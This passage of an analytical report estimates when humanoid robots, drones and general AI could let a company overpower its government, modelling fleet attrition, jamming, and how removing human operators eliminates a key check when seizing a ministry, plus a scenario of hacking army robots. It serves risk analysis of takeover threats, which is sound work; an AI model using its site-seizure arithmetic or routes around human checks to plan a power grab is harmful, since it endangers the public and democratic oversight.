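Neither sells robots, and both rely on judgement instead of a model. Lee's view overlaps with the "many years" estimate in his newsletter, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether software or hardware is holding robots back. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem. She expects developers to train robots on a very broad range of physical work, much as they taught language models to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. A company could then put better software into robots it already has. Lee thinks robot hands are still far from good enough, and he worries even more about energy use, reliability and the cost of repair. Even after someone builds a prototype with every human ability, he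 expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. If they haven't, she says, sufficiently capable AI could work it out by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for a chip plant, where a small improvement is worth a lot of money, than for the many minor suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate.

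A third disagreement, over how much human work will remain, matters more for a company that wants to do without people. Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it when it breaks. Cotra can imagine millions of robots that need only thousands of people. If Lee is right, a company could automate nearly everything and still need workers who might refuse an order.

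Both named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if the robots weren't very good, and Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on both points, because shipments have grown nearly fourfold and robots have learned new tasks from one demonstration. But Lee cares particularly about cost and repairability, and makers have published very little about how often their robots break.

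Other people expect general AI to drive advances in robotics. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes a sequence that begins with AI directing human workers. When the later stages happen therefore depends on when sufficiently capable AI arrives.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts by experts surveyed that year fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts may have been too cautious. Their median forecast gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Because a proof requires no physical manipulation, this supports earlier dates for robots' software much more than for their mechanical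 parts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who build robots have usually promised working products sooner than they could deliver them. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Understanding AI points out that a decade later, Waymo operates in 11 cities and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

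Musk's targets for Optimus have slipped too. He wanted at least a thousand of the robots doing useful work in Tesla's factory in 2025 and mass production for other companies from 2026, according to 2024 comments on Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots*. Omdia, as reported by Chan, put Tesla's 2025 shipments at a few hundred robots or fewer. Shipment counts can miss robots that a maker keeps, but even the 800 or so that the robot vendor Robozaps lists as working inside Tesla would be short of a thousand. Deliveries to outside customers are now due in late 2027.

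Analysts' forecasts of humanoid robot numbers have been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) also predicted 38,000 a year by 2030. Makers passed 10,000 in 2025 by Omdia's own count, and shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 by Counterpoint's. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 sales in China that year, then raised the figure to 28,000, and in June to 50,000. By the middle of the year, the worldwide total had passed Berg Insight's estimate of 16,000 for all of 2026, which I-Connect007 reports. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese output would grow by at most 94 per cent, but it grew much faster than that in the first half.

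Analysts have underestimated robot sales three years in a row, but their forecasts for 2030 might still be too high. All three misses came during a boom in which China's government supported manufacturers and many buyers wanted robots for shows or research. If factories don't become the main customers, sales could fall while analysts are still raising their forecasts.

The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because makers were struggling to find customers with a real use for them. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says the prediction confused whether humanoids will work commercially with whether investors will keep paying for the attempt. It says the report may still have been right to doubt that the robots will work commercially.

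A company can cross the manufacturing threshold with money alone, years before its robots can do any job well. The founders' record of predictions suggests adding several years to any date for dependable work, while the analysts' record suggests that large numbers of robots could come earlier than most analysts expect.

### A range of dates for each threshold

The ranges below are rough judgements about when the first company might pass each full test, assuming that AI keeps improving and no war or ban intervenes. A war could bring several of the dates forward, as the war in Ukraine has for drones.

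| Threshold | State in December 2026 | Plausible dates | Main disagreement | Confidence in the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose dexterity | About 99% success on some rehearsed jobs; 59% on short new tasks after one demonstration | 2030 to 2040 | Whether better software can make up for limited hands | Low |
| Work without remote operators | One agent for every 43 robotaxis in February; many humanoids still need an operator each | 2030 to 2040 | How often robots will meet situations they can't handle alone | Low |
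| Work under jamming | Drones finish the last minutes of an attack alone; no known three-day test of humanoids | 2031 to the mid-2040s | Whether models small enough to run on a robot can cope for days | Very low |
| Self-charging and self-repair | Charging works at equipped sites; a robot has replaced another's gripper | 2032 to after 2045 | Whether durability will improve with better AI or only with years of use | Very low |
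| Mass manufacture | The largest maker ships about 1,400 a month | 2028 to 2035 | Whether demand, or one owner's money, will keep production growing | Medium |
| Self-copying industry | No example | Mid-2030s to after 2075, or never | Whether robots can take over the last few per cent of human work | Very low |

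## Which threshold would change the balance most

The first threshold a company crosses may not be the one that helps it most against its government. Two thought experiments on the example fleet of 100,000 humanoids show how much each threshold would help. The give-one test raises one ability to its threshold and leaves the others at their December 2026 levels, to see whether that ability is enough by itself. The withhold-one test grants every ability except one, to see whether the fleet can do without it. The company already has its 100,000 robots in both tests, so mass manufacture only lets it build another 60,000 a month.

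Some of the abilities depend on others. A fleet that still needs operators can't fully resist jamming, and robots without general-purpose dexterity could charge themselves but could hardly repair each other.

### Which abilities the fleet can do without

| The only ability missing | Resisting enforcement | Seizing key sites | Sustained fighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose dexterity | Hardly matters | People have to open locked doors | Most broken robots stay broken |
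| Freedom from operators | Hardly matters, since stopped robots still block the way | Operators can stop the robots once they understand the plan | The fleet stops when operators refuse or lose contact |
| Resistance to jamming | Hardly matters in buildings with cables | The robots work until the state cuts their links | The fleet stops within days |
| Self-charging and self-repair | Hardly matters | A few dozen people have to swap batteries | The fleet shrinks quickly unless its robots are very durable |
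| Mass manufacture | Hardly matters | Hardly matters | The fleet halves in about a month and keeps shrinking |

A company that only wants to resist enforcement doesn't need to cross any of the five thresholds. Suppose 20 police teams work around the clock and each takes five minutes to switch off a robot and drag it away. They would clear 5,000 robots in 21 hours and 100,000 in about 17 days. Mass manufacture is the only ability that would help such a company much, because more robots take longer to clear. But a company with 100,000 robots would gain little from adding more, because the government would cut its power or freeze its accounts long before the police had finished. A company with 200 robots, which the police could clear in 50 minutes, would gain far more from mass manufacture.

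For seizing key sites, the most useful single capability is working without human operators. Suppose the company sends 3,000 robots into a ministry. If dexterity is their only new ability, they can open the doors, but remote operators still control many of them and may stop once they realise what the building is. If the robots need no operators but have poor hands, a dozen loyal employees with tools could open the locks. Another 30 people could change every robot's battery twice in a ten-hour night, at three minutes a change. The state could still jam the robots, but it would have to do so that same night.

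A small group of accomplices can do the dexterous work or maintenance that the robots can't, but making up for missing autonomy would take thousands of people. Even if its robots had all five abilities, the company would have to persuade the army's commanders to stand aside, and the robots would be little help with that.

In sustained fighting, no single ability is enough. A factory that builds 60,000 robots a month achieves little if an army can stop them all by jamming. In the withhold-one test, a fleet that lacks only resistance to jamming would be useless within days, however many robots it had.

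Whether repair or manufacture matters more depends on how long the fighting lasts. The table below assumes that an army destroys 2 per cent of the working robots a day and, unrealistically, never hits the factory. In the cases that include manufacture, the factory builds 2,000 robots a day. "Repairs" means that the fleet fixes every breakdown at once but none of the battle damage.

| Fleet of 100,000 robots | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
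| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs but no new robots | 54,500 | 29,800 | 16,200 |
| New robots but no repairs, one failure per 500 hours | 38,500 | 30,500 | 29,500 |
| New robots but no repairs, one failure per 5,000 hours | 89,400 | 84,500 | 82,100 |

If robots fail every 500 hours, repair is worth more than new production for about the first two months, but less after that. If they fail only every 5,000 hours, the fleet hardly needs repair. A company could therefore get much of the benefit of the upkeep threshold without crossing it, by building tougher robots.

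### A weakest-link model

A formula makes it easier to compare the abilities:

useful robots = number × share in working order × share able to act when cut off × share of needed tasks they can do

Being cut off covers the loss of both operators and network. In an invented example, a company with 100,000 robots and shares of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.5 has 4,750 useful robots. Doubling the fleet raises that to 9,500, while raising the second share from 0.10 to 0.90 raises it to 42,750.

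To reach 42,750 just by adding robots, the company would need 900,000 of them. At the 2025 average price of $46,000, the extra 800,000 would cost about $37 billion, whereas better software might achieve the same result with the robots the company already has. Improving the other two shares would do much less. Perfect dexterity would double the current 4,750 to 9,500, and perfect upkeep would raise it to only 5,000.

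These gains depend on how long the fleet has been operating. At one failure per 500 hours, 23.7 per cent of the robots still work after 30 days without repair, and the fleet has about 1,200 useful robots. Repair could then quadruple that number, but on the first day it could add no more than 5 per cent.

The factors multiply, so a 10 per cent rise in any of them raises the result by 10 per cent. "Weakest link" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because a chain gets stronger only when its weakest link does. The lowest share matters most here only because it has the most room to rise.

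A more serious problem is that the shares are not independent. Suppose the 10 per cent of robots that can act when cut off are the newest model and can do 90 per cent of the tasks. The company then has 8,550 useful robots instead of 4,750. But if the robots rely on a data centre for difficult jobs, losing the connection also reduces what they can do. If the share of tasks they can do falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the company has only 1,900 useful robots.

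The share of tasks is the weakest part of the formula, because a robot that can do half the tasks in a raid is not half as useful as one that can do them all. If none of the robots can open the front door, the fleet stays outside, but the missing skill doesn't matter if an accomplice opens it.

The formula also can't show how many useful robots are enough. Sixty paratroopers removed the president of Dahomey, so 4,750 robots might be far more than a company needed if everyone else stayed in barracks, but even 42,750 might be too few against an army that fought back. For seizing key sites, the formula is best at showing whether the fleet would work at all. The number of useful robots matters much more in sustained fighting.

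### The case for each threshold

The best argument for mass manufacture is a law of attrition that Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. As Davis describes it, when both sides fire aimed weapons continuously, a force's strength is its fighting quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A fleet of 4,750 robots would match an army of 20,000 soldiers only if each robot were about 18 times as effective as a soldier. In a fleet of 42,750, each robot would need to be only about a fifth as effective as a soldier.

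But Lanchester's law squares only the number of robots that can fight, so more autonomy helps as much as more production. Davis also argues that the law holds only once an army has suppressed the enemy's drones. Drones arrive in salvos, like missiles, and the naval researcher Wayne Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one if its missiles struck first. Under such attacks, crowding more machines together mostly provides more targets. A company that wants to hold a ministry has to crowd its robots into one building, where the government's reluctance to destroy its own ministry would protect them better than their numbers.

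Dexterity matters mainly for what it makes possible, such as repair and factory work, but robots can do much of the factory work with rehearsed skills. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, at human speed and, the company claims, with 99 per cent reliability. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which robots usually handle badly.

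Upkeep gives a fleet endurance, which counts for most in a long war, where a company would be weakest for other reasons.

Resistance to jamming removes the state's easiest countermeasure. A few vehicles with transmitters might stop thousands of robots that lack it, which would otherwise take days to drag away. Robots that resist jamming can also work without operators, so if a company could gain only one capability, this would strengthen its fleet more than dexterous hands would. But the company could lose this advantage once an opponent learns how the resistance works, whereas its robots' hands would work as well as before. Davis writes that each side in Ukraine has adapted to the other's electronic warfare innovations, often in less than 12 weeks.

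The ability of robots to work without human operators would probably change the balance most. It matters most for seizing key sites, where a company with a large fleet would have a better chance than in open war. It would also remove a check that works before any fighting starts, because operators can warn the government of a plot or stop the robots themselves. Jamming helps only once the government has noticed the plot.

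Engineers and data-centre staff could still refuse, but there might be only a few dozen of them.

### Whether drones matter more than humanoids

A company that wanted to fight might choose drones instead of humanoids. According to Epoch AI, the world built about 16 million drones and about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Drone tasks are also easier, since they mostly involve navigation. Rivière and Denain found that companies already sell robots that navigate on their own, while most object handling is still limited to the laboratory.

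Drones are also easier to build quickly. Epoch AI notes that Ukraine's FPV makers began in small workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and production grew to more than 2 million a year. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears in its joints. World output of the scarcest kinds could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. A company building 60,000 humanoids a month would need enough for 720,000 a year, so no company can cross the manufacturing threshold with current designs until the gear makers expand.

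Ukraine's drone output has kept rising. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the country produces 10 million drones a year, and he wants to double that with foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year, not counting bombers, winged drones and interceptors. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, which reports his estimate, adds that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. Together, the two countries' FPV drones would about equal the number of drones of all kinds that Epoch AI counted worldwide in 2025.

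These drones do much of the killing in the war. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) puts Russian casualties from attack drones at 302,000 between January and late October. ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency, so its figure may be too high, but even half that number would far exceed the casualties humanoid robots have caused.

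Humanoids would also be expensive targets. Each hit with a simple FPV drone in Ukraine costs roughly $2,300, so if one hit were enough, an army could destroy a $46,000 robot for a twentieth of its price.

Drone production is probably not the threshold that would change the balance most, because a private company crossed it long ago without becoming a rival to its government. DJI, based in Shenzhen, dominates the civilian drone market. The Drone Girl (2025), a website about drones, reports that DJI made 83 per cent of the drones that the detection company Dedrone picked up in 2025, including in conflict zones. That figure may overstate DJI's share if its drones' signals are easier to recognise. According to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025), DJI's farm-drone business alone shipped more than 200,000 drones in 2025, twice the size of the example fleet.

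DJI makes these drones but doesn't command them. DJI Agriculture (2026) counted more than 600,000 of its farm drones in use at the end of 2025 and more than 600,000 trained operators. A maker that wanted a fleet would have to keep its drones instead of selling them, or take control of its customers' drones through a software update and depend on other people to have charged them.

The state is a major buyer of drones in Ukraine. The defense ministry's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Mass production of drones in Ukraine has strengthened the government's own forces.

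Davis writes that more drones currently mean more handlers and maintainers, and that it is easier to replace a lawyer with AI than a mechanic. Companies have largely solved drone manufacturing, and drones hardly need dexterity, but the need for people remains one of the main limits, as it does for humanoids. The number of drones one person can command, together with the number a private owner keeps, would be a better warning sign than production. Explosives also matter. Russia plans 7.8 million warheads alongside its 7.3 million FPV drones, and a government can control the sale of explosives much more tightly than the sale of small motors.

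For some purposes, drones are a poor substitute for ground forces. Firsov says Russia can take territory only through infantry assaults, although drones have forced it to send two to four soldiers at a time rather than the 30 to 50 it once sent. A corporation's drones could make it dangerous for troops to approach a ministry, but they couldn't search its offices or guard the people inside.

Rivière and Denain point out that humanoids are rarely the best machine for industrial work either. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which has an arm and no legs, unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than a person can, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. A company that planned to use force would probably want a mixture of robot arms in the factory, drones outside, and humanoids for stairs and doors. Robot dogs could do some of the patrolling. Makers built about 81,000 four-legged robots in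 2025, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

On this view, progress in humanoids matters most for seizing key sites. Cheap drones would matter more than humanoids in sustained fighting, and almost any heavy machine can block a corridor.

### Whether general AI would bring the thresholds together

A single advance in AI might be enough to cross most of the five thresholds. Binder expects AI that can do every remote job to run robots too, and points out that people have long done a lot with simple machines. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable. If robots need better control rather than better hardware, such AI would both replace the operators and greatly improve dexterity. It could also diagnose faults and manage factories.

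Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disagrees. AI can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but it has to try a robot in the physical world to find out whether it works better, which is slow and expensive. Better simulations would help, but the article predicts that even superintelligent software will run into the limits of the robots' hardware. Split hooks partly support Binder, since they show how much a patient user can do with a crude hand, but they don't show that a hand with dozens of small moving parts will last.

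Durability would probably improve more slowly than software. AI might design a better joint in an afternoon, but a 5,000-hour wear test takes about 208 days even if the robot never stops. Testing a thousand robots at once would reveal random faults sooner, but it wouldn't show any sooner how a gear wears after 4,000 hours. Engineers can speed up some tests with heavier loads, though these may wear the parts out differently.

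Manufacturing would lag too. Forethought points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas going from one perfect humanoid to millions would take years. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Even in the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Money would hardly be an obstacle. By Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

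The expansion would also require many workers. Epoch AI estimates that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run. A company whose software could already replace its operators would still depend on those construction and factory workers.

A company that already owned 100,000 robots could send the new software to all of them overnight, without waiting for new factories. If the update raised both the share of robots able to act when cut off and the share of tasks they can do to 0.9, the number of useful robots in the weakest-link model would rise about sixteenfold, from 4,750 to nearly 77,000. An inspector counting robots would not detect this change.

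The result depends heavily on where the AI runs. If it needs a data centre, the share of robots able to act when cut off from it stays at 0.10, and the same update gives only 8,550 useful robots. The most capable models are likely to run in data centres first, so resistance to jamming could lag behind the other software gains.

General AI might also give the company better options than using its own fleet, such as hacking the army's robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with far better hacking tools than anyone else breaks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A company with the same advantage could try something similar. It would have a better chance if one developer's AI had designed most of the robots, because they might share flaws. It would have far less to hack if the army still relied mainly on soldiers.
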